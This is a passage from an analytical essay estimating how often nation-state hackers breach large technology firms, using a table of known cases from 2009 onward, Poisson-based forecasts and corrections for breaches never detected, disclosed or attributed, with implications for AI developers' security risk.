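Before Google's announcement in January 2010, companies rarely admitted that a foreign state had broken in, so a lack of known cases in earlier years is weak evidence that there were none. A count can reasonably start in 2009, the year of Aurora. However, choosing a period that starts with a breach slightly inflates the rate, so the calculation is worth repeating from 2010, which excludes Aurora.

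The count can reasonably stop at the end of 2025, because the record for 2026 is less complete than for earlier years. Some intrusions from 2024 and 2025 are probably not yet publicly known either, so those two years will look safer than they were.

Each breach also needs a single date, and the year of first known access is the right one for estimating how often states get in. For NXP, that is 2017, when the hackers got in, rather than 2020, when investigators found them, or 2023, when the public heard. The date of first access is sometimes uncertain, as with Microsoft's stolen signing key. That breach goes under 2023, when the group is first known to have used the key, although the theft may have happened in 2021.

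### How sure to be that it was a state

The rule for Cloudflare was to accept the victim's own judgement that a state was responsible. The new cases support this rule, provided that the judgement of a government or an independent investigator also counts. Juniper and F5 both said that a state had attacked them but did not say which. Counting state breaches does not require knowing the country, so both qualify without relying on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The evidence for NXP is weaker because the attribution comes from a newspaper's investigation. A stricter rule requiring a government to name the responsible country would exclude Juniper, NXP, F5 and Cloudflare.

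Attributions also come late. A count made in early 2016 would have left out both Yahoo and Juniper, because neither the companies nor prosecutors had yet blamed a state for the breaches.

### How deep the intruder must get

Footholds are too common and too poorly recorded to count. Each of the thousands of organisations that installed the tampered Orion update might qualify. North Korea also places workers in remote jobs at technology firms under false identities, mostly to earn money. These workers meet the definition of a foothold because they can log in to a company account from their first day. A large company probably has at least one foothold of some kind in most years, so the rate would be close to 100 percent and of little use.

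A count restricted to breaches of critical secrets is too narrow, because only a handful of cases remain. A sensible minimum is access to internal communications. An AI developer's research ideas can leak from its email, and the victim is likely to investigate a breach that serious. A stricter count, with source code as the minimum, is a useful check.

The main count excludes the NSA and GCHQ's tapping of Google's cables because nobody is known to have entered Google's network. A broader definition of a breach would include it.

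### Counting campaigns or victims

Suppose one campaign breaches eight of 100 firms observed over ten years. Counting victims gives eight breaches in 1,000 firm-years, or 0.8 percent a year, while counting the campaign once gives 0.1 percent. The right average for estimating a particular firm's chance of being a victim is 0.8 percent.

The eight breaches are still much weaker evidence than eight separate operations would be, because they all came from one campaign. If the hackers had chosen another industry, the count would have been zero. With only one campaign, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower than 0.8 percent. It is therefore best to calculate the rate from the number of victims and to judge its reliability by the number of campaigns.

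Two intrusions at the same firm count as one breach if the intruders returned using something they stole the first time, as at Cloudflare. Juniper's two intrusions count as separate breaches because the hackers returned after about two years and no public evidence shows that they relied on what they had taken before.

### The cases

The first 20 rows of the table meet these rules for technology firms in general. The last five each fail one of them. A dash means there is no reliable public figure for dwell time.

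| Firm | First known access | Actor | Who attributed it | Depth of access | Dwell time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2009 | China-linked group | Google | Source code | Disputed: 2 days to over a year |
| RSA | 2011 | China-linked group | US review board | Critical secret | About 5 days |
| Juniper | 2012 | APT5 (China) | Juniper; press named China | Source code | About 3 years for the altered code |
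| Juniper | 2014 | APT5 (China) | Juniper; press named China | Source code | 1 to 2 years for the master password |
| Yahoo | 2014 | FSB (Russia) | US prosecutors | Critical secret | 1 to 11 months |
| HPE | By 2016 | APT10 (China) | US prosecutors; press named HPE | Internal communications | – |
| NXP | 2017 | Chimera (China) | Dutch press | Source code (chip designs) | Just over 2 years |
| Microsoft | 2020 | SVR (Russia) | US and British governments | Source code | At least a few weeks |
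| FireEye | 2020 | SVR (Russia) | US government | Source code | – |
| Unisys | 2020 | SVR (Russia) | US government | Internal communications | Up to 16 months |
| Avaya | 2020 | SVR (Russia) | US government | Internal communications | – |
| Mimecast | By January 2021 | SVR (Russia) | US government | Critical secret | – |
| Microsoft | 2021 | Storm-0558 (China) | Microsoft | Internal communications | – |
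| Microsoft | 2021 | SVR (Russia) | Microsoft | Internal communications | – |
| Microsoft | 2023 | Storm-0558 (China) | Microsoft; US review board | Critical secret | 1 month; perhaps 2 years for the key |
| HPE | 2023 | SVR (Russia) | HPE | Internal communications | 7 months |
| Cloudflare | 2023 | Unnamed state | Cloudflare | Source code | 9 days in November |
| Microsoft | 2023 | SVR (Russia) | Microsoft | Source code | 7 weeks |
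| F5 | 2023 | Unnamed state | F5; press named China | Source code | About 20 months |
| TeamViewer | 2024 | SVR (Russia) | TeamViewer | Internal communications | – |
| Seven other Cloud Hopper providers | From 2014 | APT10 (China) | US prosecutors; press named the firms | Foothold | – |
| Check Point | 2020 | SVR (Russia) | US government | Foothold | – |
| Okta | 2023 | Unknown | Nobody | Internal communications | Nearly 3 weeks |
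| Unnamed BRICKSTORM victims | Before 2025 in many cases | Suspected China-linked groups | Google | Up to source code | 393 days on average |
| OpenAI | 2026 | North Korea-linked group | Google | Foothold | – |

The five large companies account for six of the 20 breaches, one at Google and five at Microsoft. If Storm-0558 took the signing key during its 2021 intrusion, the two breaches by that group count as one and the six become five. In four of the six, the attackers reached source code or a critical secret.

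Five of the 20 breaches in the table come from a single Russian effort in 2020 and early 2021, so the table holds fewer than 20 independent events. It is also probably incomplete outside the five large companies, because nobody has searched for breaches at every other technology firm as thoroughly.

### Public lists of incidents

Several organisations keep lists of cyber incidents that could save some of this work. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tracks operations it believes were state-sponsored. Its NXP entry gives the group, the suspected state and the type of incident. But the entry is dated November 2023, when the breach became public, so sorting the tracker by date would put the breach about six years too late. The tracker also has no field for depth of access, which readers have to work out from a sentence or two of description.

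The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, run by a group of research institutes, records more about each attribution, including who made it, so it is the better source for testing a stricter or looser rule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, publishes a simple chronological list of significant incidents. The list includes large financial crimes as well as state espionage, so a reader has to separate the two.

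These lists are good for checking whether a search has missed a case. But they draw on much the same news stories and official statements, so a breach that appears in all three is no better established than one that appears in a single list. They also leave out companies that have never been breached, so even complete lists would not provide the denominator.

### CrowdStrike's 58 percent

In June 2026 CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated Cloudflare's breach, reported that China-linked groups had carried out more than 58 percent of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against the technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026. This is a share of past intrusions, so it does not measure the chance that China will breach a technology company.

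If CrowdStrike saw 100 state intrusions in the year, each at a different firm, and 58 were Chinese, China's share would be 58 percent regardless of how many firms the sector had. But China would have breached 5.8 percent of firms in a sector of 1,000, and only 0.058 percent in a sector of 100,000. China's share can also fall while the danger from China stays the same. If Chinese groups made 58 intrusions again the following year and all other states doubled theirs from 42 to 84, China's share would drop to 41 percent.

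It is not entirely clear what the 58 percent is a share of. The same press release attributes 47 percent of "state-sponsored interactive intrusions" in the sector to one North Korean group, which gets its members hired as remote IT workers. An interactive intrusion is one in which a person types commands instead of leaving the work to malware. The two shares total 105 percent, so they cannot describe the same set of intrusions. Perhaps CrowdStrike excludes the fake employees from its "targeted" intrusions, which would be reasonable. But the CrowdStrike podcast page describes the 58 percent as a share of interactive intrusions, which cannot be correct if the 47 percent figure is correct.

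CrowdStrike also doesn't consistently distinguish attempted breaches from successful ones. It said in a press release that one Chinese group's password-guessing campaign "impacted" more than 340 organisations, but wrote in a blog post that the group had conducted attacks "against" them. Guessing passwords at 340 organisations takes little effort, and the group could have got into far fewer of them.

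According to TechInformed, the sector includes makers of computer hardware and chips, software companies and IT consultants, most of which have little in common with Google or OpenAI. CrowdStrike also sees mainly its own customers and the incidents it investigates. It does not publish how many technology firms it watches or how many of them had no intrusion, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for its customers. The 58 percent is therefore useful mainly for dividing up a risk estimated by other means. If a developer faced a 10 percent yearly chance of a state breach, and the same shares applied to it, a little under 6 percentage points of that would come from China.

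## Computing a breach rate from the cases

Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Meta together had six publicly known state breaches from 2009 through 2025. Five companies over 17 years make 85 *firm-years*, so the breach rate averages about 7 percent per firm per year.

Six breaches are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, so forecasting from that average requires a model. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published estimate. It gives the chance of a breach that becomes public. The chance of any breach, including undetected or undisclosed ones, must be higher.

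### From a count to a probability

The *Poisson model* is the usual starting point for rare events. It assumes that breaches happen at a constant average rate and that one breach doesn't change the chance of another. If the rate is λ breaches per firm-year, the chance of no breach in t firm-years is e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.07, a firm has a 70 percent chance of getting through five years without a breach.

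Nobody knows the true rate, however. Six breaches in 85 firm-years could come from a rate of 5 percent with bad luck or 10 percent with good luck. The calculation therefore averages over all possible rates, weighting each by how plausible it is.

The weights start from a prior. The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. Its attraction is that the forecast comes out the same whether one thinks in breaches per year or in years between breaches. The next step is to multiply each weight by the chance that the rate would have produced the actual record, k breaches in T firm-years. The new weights are proportional to λ^(k−0.5) × e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λt) with these weights gives the chance of no breach, and subtracting that from one gives the chance of at least one:

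P = 1 − (T/(T+t))^(k+0.5)

For one firm over the next five years, k is 6, T is 85 and t is 5. Raising 85/90 to the power 6.5 gives 0.69, so the chance of at least one publicly known state breach is about 31 percent. For a single year, it is about 7 percent. For all five firms over five years, t is 25 and the chance of at least one such breach is about 81 percent.

These figures are less precise than they look. Even if every assumption of the model held, the record would be compatible with yearly rates from about 3.5 to 13 percent (a 90 percent range). Over five years, that is a 16 to 48 percent chance of a breach at a given firm.

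### How much the prior matters

Many forecasters would instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S+1)/(T+2) after S successes in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* why it works badly for events spread over time. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 67 percent chance of no earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52 percent. The same problem would arise with breaches, since 85 firm-years could also be counted as 1,020 firm-months.

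Sevilla and Erdil avoid it by using the same Poisson model with a different prior. Their formula uses k+1 instead of k+0.5, which works like adding one imaginary breach to the record rather than half of one. It gives 33 percent for one firm over five years, so the choice of prior hardly matters with six breaches on record.

When a company has no breach on record, its estimated breach rate comes almost entirely from the imaginary fraction of a breach that the method adds to the count. Suppose a hypothetical AI developer has gone five years without a known state breach. Based on that record alone, the Jeffreys prior gives a 29 percent chance of a breach in the next five years, and Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 50 percent. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does poorly when the observation period is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait. A young developer's clean record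 is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. The larger companies' longer record is more useful, even though those companies are a looser match.

### Aurora and the start date

Starting the count with Aurora slightly inflates the rate. Sevilla and Erdil advise excluding the first event in such cases, because an event that is guaranteed to be in the count provides no evidence about the rate. Excluding Aurora lowers their figure from 33 to 29 percent.

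Starting the Jeffreys calculation in 2010 instead removes Aurora and five firm-years, leaving five breaches in 80 firm-years. This lowers the result from 31 percent to 28 percent. The correction is sound but small, and the table shows that other choices change the result more.

| What goes into the count | Breaches | Firm-years | Chance for one firm over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main count, 2009–2025 | 6 | 85 | 31% |
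| Start in 2010, without Aurora | 5 | 80 | 28% |
| Storm-0558's two breaches at Microsoft counted as one | 5 | 85 | 27% |
| Only source code or a critical secret | 4 | 85 | 23% |
| Only a critical secret | 1 | 85 | 8% |
| 2026 included, with no new state breach | 6 | 90 | 30% |
| 2026 included, with Meta's GitHub breach counted | 7 | 90 | 33% |
| Only 2020–2025 | 5 | 30 | 57% |
| Microsoft alone | 5 | 17 | 76% |
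| The other four firms | 1 | 68 | 10% |

The stricter count of four breaches leaves out two intrusions at Microsoft in 2021 that reached internal documents and a support agent's customer data. This count is better for readers who care mainly about a developer's code and training methods. If it also starts in 2010, the chance falls to 19 percent.

Meta's breach shows how a later attribution could change such counts. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that hackers used stolen credentials to take source code and employees' data from Meta's repositories on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Nobody appears to have blamed a state, so the breach does not belong in the main count. But attributions often come years late, as they did for Juniper. If a state turns out to be responsible, the overall figure will barely change, but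 the figure for the four firms other than Microsoft will rise from about 10 percent to about 15 percent.

### Microsoft and the other four

Five of the six breaches happened at Microsoft. If all five firms faced the same risk, there would be less than a 1 percent chance of any one firm suffering at least five of the six. The firms almost certainly differ, either in how often states breach them or in how often those breaches become public. The stricter count, where Microsoft has three of four breaches, is weaker evidence of a difference, because equal risks would produce that much concentration about 14 percent of the time.

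Statisticians have found the same pattern in larger data sets. In a Poisson model, the variance of the counts, a measure of how widely they spread, equals their average. Leslie (2019), in *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions*, found that the number of intrusions per organisation varied more than this. A *negative binomial* model, which allows for the extra spread, fitted better. It predicted intrusions from factors such as the number of computers on the network and how often people broke the organisation's security rules. The five large companies average 1.2 breaches with a variance of 4.7, almost four times the average, but five companies are far too few to fit a negative binomial model properly.

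The 31 percent is therefore an average of two very different risks. Microsoft's record gives 76 percent over five years, or 59 percent on the stricter count, and the other four firms' combined record gives 10 percent. If an AI developer were equally likely to resemble any of the five firms, its risk would be 0.2 × 76 + 0.8 × 10, or about 23 percent. This is lower than 31 percent because so many of the breaches behind that figure happened at Microsoft.

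If the developer were as likely to resemble Microsoft as to resemble the other firms, the figure would be 43 percent. Its resemblance to Microsoft therefore affects the figure far more than the choice of prior or start date does.

Dropping Microsoft as an outlier would be a mistake if the purpose is to forecast the risk to companies that states badly want to get into, since it may be the only one of the five in which several state groups have shown such persistent interest. But anyone who applies the Microsoft figure to an AI developer needs to argue that the developer is a comparable target with comparable weaknesses.

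### Breaches that come in clusters

All five of Microsoft's breaches began between 2020 and 2023, and none of the five firms had a breach in the ten years from 2010 to 2019. At a constant rate of six breaches in 17 years, the probability of ten years without a breach would be about 3 percent. That figure somewhat overstates how surprising the gap is, because the gap was chosen after looking at the record, but a constant rate still fits the record badly.

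Hacking breaches in general cluster in time too. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) found that a Poisson model could not describe the times between publicly reported hacking incidents. The length of one gap helped predict the length of the next, which should not happen if incidents are independent.

Clusters of breaches have several possible causes, with different implications for a forecast. One breach may lead to another, as when intruders return with stolen passwords. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that over 60 percent of companies with recorded cyber losses had been attacked more than once between 2008 and 2020. But repeated attacks would also be common if some companies were more attractive or more careless than others, so this figure cannot separate the two explanations.

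The underlying rate may also have risen. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework &amp; beyond* (2019) estimated that hacking breaches exposing more than 10,000 people's records grew by 8 percent a year between 2005 and 2017, and those exposing more than a million by 19 percent. If state breaches have also become more common, the record since 2020 is a better guide than the full 17 years. It implies a 57 percent chance that a given firm will be breached at least once in five years. However, the period since 2020 starts with a breach, just as the 17-year period starts with Aurora, and Microsoft was the victim of every breach in it. Leaving out the first breach lowers the figure to 50 percent.

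A third possibility is that companies and investigators have become better at finding and reporting breaches. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation* mentions this explanation for a recent jump in its own data. If so, the five firms may have had breaches between 2010 and 2019 that never became public, which would make the true rate for those years higher than the public cases indicate.

### One supplier, many victims

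The Poisson model also treats each firm's breach as an independent event, but the SolarWinds campaign reached Microsoft, FireEye, Mimecast and others in one operation. A similar case came to light in October 2026. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how a group it calls Storm-0940 compromised ConnectWise, a supplier of software to IT service companies, and misused application credentials in customers' Microsoft 365 systems. The group, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX, the AI hacking tool that also turned up in the WorkOS breach. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the campaign reached more than 2,250 tenants, with 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

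A count of state breaches could not include all 2,250 victims, because some sign-in attempts may have failed. But if even a small share succeeded, those breaches would outnumber all the breaches in the case table, and all would come from one operation. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which examines incidents that spread to several organisations, found that compromises of suppliers caused the largest losses and harmed the most secondary victims.

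Shared suppliers hardly affect the calculation for a single firm, because a breach counts the same however the intruders got in. They do affect the chance that at least one of several firms is breached. The 81 percent figure for five firms assumes that their breaches are independent once the rate is known. If instead every breach came through a common supplier and hit all five firms at once, the chance of at least one victim would be 31 percent, the same as for each firm alone, but every breach would have five victims. These five firms are somewhere between the two extremes, probably closer to independence, since only one of the six breaches came through a supplier's software.

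*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found signs that events spill over from company to company in only three categories: malicious data breaches, lost or stolen data, and privacy violations. State espionage is closest to malicious data breaches, so the finding is another reason not to rely on the figure for five firms.

### What a company does after a breach

The formula counts an old breach as much as a recent one, whatever the company has done since. Google's full record of one breach in 17 years gives a 32 percent chance of another within five years. If its rebuild after Aurora made the earlier record irrelevant, only the 16 years since then should count, and because they include no known breach, the chance falls to 13 percent. The lower figure seems more accurate for publicly known breaches, given how thoroughly Google changed its login system, but the rebuild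 cannot have changed everything that made Google vulnerable.

Microsoft's repairs are too recent to judge in this way. The case table has no state breach at Microsoft that began in 2024 or 2025, but at its earlier rate of five in 17 years, two years in a row without a breach would happen about 56 percent of the time even if nothing had improved. Some intrusions from those years may also still come to light. Microsoft would need roughly ten years without a breach for that record alone to be strong evidence of a lower rate, since the chance of such a gap at the old rate is about 5 percent.

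### Published frequencies for large companies

Published studies of cyber incidents cover thousands of companies, which avoids the problem of a tiny sample. The best known come from the Cyentia Institute, an American research firm. Its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses data on more than 150,000 incidents and puts a typical organisation's chance of at least one significant incident at 9.3 percent a year, up from 2.5 percent in 2008. For the information sector, the figure is 8.4 percent. Companies with over $100 billion in annual revenue, which include all five here, have 3.46 times the median organisation's chance. Multiplying 9.3 percent by 3.46 gives roughly 32 percent a year.

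Cyentia Institute counts much more than state breaches. Its figure includes any publicly reported event that harmed the secrecy, accuracy or availability of an organisation's information, such as ransomware, fraud, lost laptops, accidental disclosures and system failures. Because nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide, Cyentia divides by the number in its incident database, all of which have had at least one incident. It calls the result an upper-bound estimate and defends it as suitable for cautious planning. But leaving out organisations with no recorded incidents is the same mistake as calculating a rate from famous cases, so the 9.3 percent is probably too high for a typical organisation.

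The study reports that companies above $100 billion had "620 times more incidents" than there are companies of that size. This makes sense only as a comparison of shares, meaning that these companies' share of incidents is 620 times their share of all firms. If 620 were the number of incidents per company, 20 such companies would have had 12,400 incidents, more than the roughly 12,000 a year that the study counts for all organisations together.

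Estimates for large companies also vary with the method. Claims Journal reported in 2020 that an earlier Cyentia study had put the annual chance of a data breach at about 50 percent for the 250 largest US firms by revenue. That is higher than the 32 percent derived from the newer study, even though most of those firms have less than $100 billion in revenue and should be at lower risk.

Most of this research finds that a firm's size affects its chance of a breach. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) estimated that this chance grows with the firm's market value to the power of about 0.6, so a company worth ten times as much would be about four times as likely to suffer a breach. The estimate is for thefts of personal data, where a bigger company has more records to steal and more ways in. It may not hold for state espionage, where a small company with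 one valuable secret can be a better target than a large retailer.

Cyentia also found that the risk for companies above $100 billion has fallen, by 50 percent according to its summary and by a third according to its main text, while the typical organisation's risk has almost quadrupled since 2008. But five of the six state breaches in the main count began in the second half of the period. Large companies may have become better at stopping ordinary criminals without becoming much better at stopping states, though five breaches at a single company are weak evidence for that.

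Publicly known state breaches are a subset of publicly known incidents, so they should be no more frequent. The four firms other than Microsoft are well within that limit, with state breaches at 1.5 percent a year against roughly 32 percent for incidents of every kind. Microsoft's state breaches alone come to 29 percent a year, nearly the rate that Cyentia's figures imply for all incidents at a company of its size. Either Microsoft has far more incidents than other companies of its size, or the estimate is too low. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025, web summary) warns that industry-wide averages can misstate many organisations' exposure.

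## Correcting for breaches nobody saw or disclosed

The 31 percent figure for one large company over five years is based only on breaches that were detected, disclosed and then attributed to a state by the victim, a government or an outside investigator. Some state breaches are lost at each step, and the losses compound. If 80 percent made it through each step, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, would end up on record as state breaches.

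### Detection

Mandiant, Google's security consulting arm, investigates breaches for clients and publishes yearly statistics about them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the median dwell time, or how long an intruder goes undetected, at 14 days for all intrusions investigated in 2025 and 122 days for espionage. The median for all intrusions in 2015 was 146 days, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same data. The overall median has fallen by about 90% since 2015, but spies now go undetected for almost as long as a typical intruder did then.

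A company that finds intruders after 400 days can still report them, so a long dwell time doesn't by itself keep a breach out of the count. But the intruders may finish and leave before anyone finds them. If the chance of discovery were the same every day and half of all intrusions were discovered within 122 days, a group that needed only 60 days would leave unnoticed about 71 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because Mandiant can measure dwell time only for intrusions that somebody eventually found.

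A company can still discover a breach after the intruders have gone if it has kept its logs. Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard retention period. The median dwell time in espionage cases is 122 days, so in more than half of them the logs of the first break-in will have expired by the time anyone looks for them. Incomplete logs also distort the dates of a breach. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that Storm-0558 had taken its data on 21 June 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that logs examined later put the first access on 6 June.

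The BRICKSTORM intrusions, in which suspected Chinese groups stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days, show how spies can go undetected for so long. Larsen, in *BRICKSTORM*, explained that the groups often targeted network appliances and VMware systems, which run many virtual computers on one machine and often go unmonitored. Kutscher adds that network appliances have little storage, so investigators find few traces on them. The law firm Lowenstein told its clients that evidence of the initial break-in is often unavailable because so much time has passed.

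CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reported that the Brickstorm campaign had reached dozens of organisations and dated back at least three years. In September 2025, Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. If Google is right, more breaches from 2023 to 2025 should be discovered during 2027.

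Many victims learn of a breach from somebody else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation found the first evidence in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent a year earlier. An outside body alerted the victim in 34 percent, according to Briefly. The remaining 14 percent presumably includes cases in which attackers announced themselves, as ransomware groups do. Outside warnings also came later, with a median dwell time of 25 days, compared with nine days when the victim found the breach, according to a summary on longform.social.

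Outsiders alerted the victim in at least four of the 20 breaches in the case table: Avaya, NXP, HPE (2023) and Microsoft (2023). But outsiders can notice only breaches that affect their own systems or turn up in their own investigations. The State Department detected the group that stole Microsoft's signing key because the group used the key to access the department's mailboxes. Customers have nothing to notice when a group only copies a company's source code, so code theft is probably harder to detect than spying on customers.

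Victims can remain unaware of a breach even after a direct warning. Some victims of the 2023 email theft told the FBI that they had mistaken Microsoft's notices for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, but he changed it anyway, without using the link. He learned what had happened when the FBI contacted him a month later.

### Disclosure

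Operation Aurora reached more than two dozen companies besides Google, including Yahoo, Adobe, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which cites the Council on Foreign Relations, Google was the only victim that both confirmed it had been attacked and publicly blamed China. The actual disclosure rate was much higher than the one in 25 or so this suggests, because other companies may have admitted an attack without naming a country, and several victims were identified in other ways. The case table nevertheless counts the whole campaign as a single breach, at Google.

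American companies had fewer legal duties to disclose breaches in 2010 than they have now. In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule on cyber incidents, which took effect on 18 December 2023, according to the law firm Debevoise (2025). The rule requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about any *material* incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They must file within four business days and describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely material impact, according to Loeb, another law firm.

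The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. As *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a seller of SEC data, explains, the company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but this may still take weeks. The company can also delay filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

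F5 used this exception. According to its SEC filing, the Justice Department approved the delay on 12 September 2025. The company filed on 15 October, 67 days after it learned of the intrusion. It released updates to its BIG-IP software when it announced the breach and urged customers to install them quickly, according to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*. Since the intruders knew about some unfixed flaws, there was a good case for preparing the updates before disclosing the breach. Such a delay lowers a count of disclosed breaches made in September but not one made a year later.

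The materiality test can keep a breach out of the record permanently, because espionage rarely stops a company's business or costs it much money in the short run. F5 made a filing after a state stole its source code, even though it reported no material impact on its operations. Another company might decide that a similar theft did not require a filing.

Companies have filed few of these reports so far. Debevoise counted 26 companies that had used the mandatory form by February 2025, out of the thousands listed on American exchanges, and many early filers said the incident had not been material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use that form only for material incidents. The law firm Greenberg Traurig found that 15 companies used it between April 2024 and early 2025, while 26 reported voluntarily on a different form. The voluntary reports are a reason for some optimism, since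 those companies did not have to file.

SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* reports that, before the rule, companies disclosed only 43 percent of 2021 breaches in SEC filings, after an average delay of 79 days. This figure is hard to use because calculating it required an existing list of breaches, presumably drawn from other public sources. If so, it measures how often companies reported known breaches in SEC filings, and breaches that nobody disclosed anywhere are missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

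The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule does not apply to privately held companies, and OpenAI, then privately held, did not publicly disclose a 2023 breach. The rule also may not last. *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (Anagnosti and Llewellyn, 2025) described continuing efforts to rescind it after Republican appointees gained a majority on the Commission.

### Attribution

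Attribution is the easiest filter to check from outside, because a breach can be public even if nobody has blamed it on a state. Anyone can list the unattributed breaches and give each a probability of being a state's work, as the earlier example did for Okta (0.6). This would change little for the five large companies, because the closest candidates up to 2025 are the 2013 malware infections at Facebook and Apple, and neither is known to have gone beyond a foothold. Observers can also blame a state wrongly, a risk the WorkOS case illustrates.

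Most of the missing breaches at these five companies, if there are many, must therefore be ones that nobody detected or nobody disclosed.

### What RAND's interviewees said

The strongest evidence that many attacks stay hidden comes from people with access to secret information. RAND reports that many of the national security experts it spoke to said the "vast majority" of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. These experts could know only about attacks that somebody had detected, so undetected attacks would add to the hidden total.

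A "vast majority" might mean that fewer than one attack in five becomes public, but there are several reasons not to apply that share directly to Google or Microsoft. RAND interviewed only six government specialists in information security and publishes no number to support their impression. Their statement is also about highly resourced attacks, which RAND equates with its rare OC5 operations, and someone who guesses the password of an old test account is not necessarily running one. The officials may also have been thinking of attacks on armies, ministries and foreign governments, which have no investors to inform and strong reasons to keep quiet.

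RAND adds that most operations by advanced state groups last for years before anyone discovers them. That fits Juniper's altered code and the F5 breach, but it is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. Perhaps RAND meant the most capable groups, while Mandiant's clients also face many less capable ones. Both sets of evidence suggest that some breaches stay hidden, but neither shows how many there are at large technology firms.

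### The corrected rate

The correction itself is simple. Let d be the fraction of state breaches that pass all three filters. If breaches happen at a rate of λ per firm-year, breaches that enter the record happen at a rate of dλ. The chance of seeing k of them in T firm-years then depends on λ × dT where it used to depend on λT. Following the same steps as before, with the same prior, gives:

P = 1 − (dT/(dT+t))^(k+0.5)

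85 firm-years in which half of all breaches became public provide as much evidence as 42.5 firm-years in which all of them did. The forecast period, t, stays the same because the aim is now to predict any breach, public or not. The uncorrected formula still applies when predicting only breaches that become public.

The stricter count covers the four breaches that reached source code or a critical secret. It is the natural one to correct because an AI developer would fear those losses most. The table also gives results for the main count of six breaches and for the four firms other than Microsoft, which had one breach between them. Each percentage is the chance that a given firm suffers at least one breach in five years.

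| Fraction public (d) | Source code or deeper | Hidden breaches implied by that count | Main count | Firms other than Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 0 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 29% | About 1 | 39% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4 | 51% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 12 | 75% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 36 | 95% | 56% |

The value of d is a judgement, because nobody has measured it for these companies and it can't be estimated from the four known breaches. Those breaches are as consistent with a low breach rate and full publicity as with a high breach rate and hardly any publicity. But lowering d from 1 to 0.25 raises the stricter figure by 38 percentage points, far more than changing the prior or the start date does.

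Being unsure about d also raises the estimate slightly. If we consider 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 equally likely, the average of the three results is 43 percent, compared with 39 percent using 0.5 alone.

The d in the formula applies to the five firms that supplied the record. Being secretive about breaches doesn't make an AI developer more likely to suffer one, so the developer's own openness doesn't affect this step. It matters later, when someone treats the developer's lack of reported breaches as a sign of good security.

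### Why d may be high for the largest firms

Large cloud providers get far more scrutiny than most companies. Governments keep their email with Microsoft and pay analysts to watch for anything odd in it. Outside researchers, such as those at Wiz, check Microsoft's explanations, and a federal board spent months questioning the company. Google and Microsoft also employ many of the people who track state hackers. When a breach exposes customers' data, the provider usually has to warn them, and a warning sent to hundreds of people is hard to keep secret. Microsoft even disclosed the infection of one support agent's computer in 2021, which suggests that it doesn't hide every breach it could.

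This scrutiny is best at exposing breaches that affect customers. It would do much less to expose the secret copying of code or a breach like that of Google's surveillance-order database, which took three years to become public.

Correcting too much is also a danger, because a small enough d makes any record compatible with a high risk. If the five firms had no public state breaches in 85 firm-years, the formula with d at 0.02 would still give each of them about a 50 percent chance of a breach within five years. Nothing the public could plausibly learn would then count against the claim that states breach every firm, so the claim would be useless to a forecaster.

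The remedy is to choose d in advance and accept what it implies. Setting d at 0.25 implies about twelve hidden breaches, each reaching at least source code, at five closely watched companies since 2009. If each had a 5 percent chance per year of coming to light through a leak, an indictment or a later investigation, the chance that all twelve would stay hidden for another ten years is about 0.2 percent. Ten years with none revealed would therefore be a good reason to raise d, though a weaker one if most of the twelve had left no traces to find.

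For these five firms, 0.5 seems a reasonable central value for the share of breaches that are known, which allows for as many hidden breaches as known ones. A value of 0.1 would mean 36 hidden breaches of this depth, which is hard to believe of companies watched by so many customers and rivals. A value above 0.75 would require better detection of spies than Mandiant's figures suggest most organisations have. Others could reasonably choose 0.3 or 0.7 from the same evidence.

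### Evidence that could narrow the range

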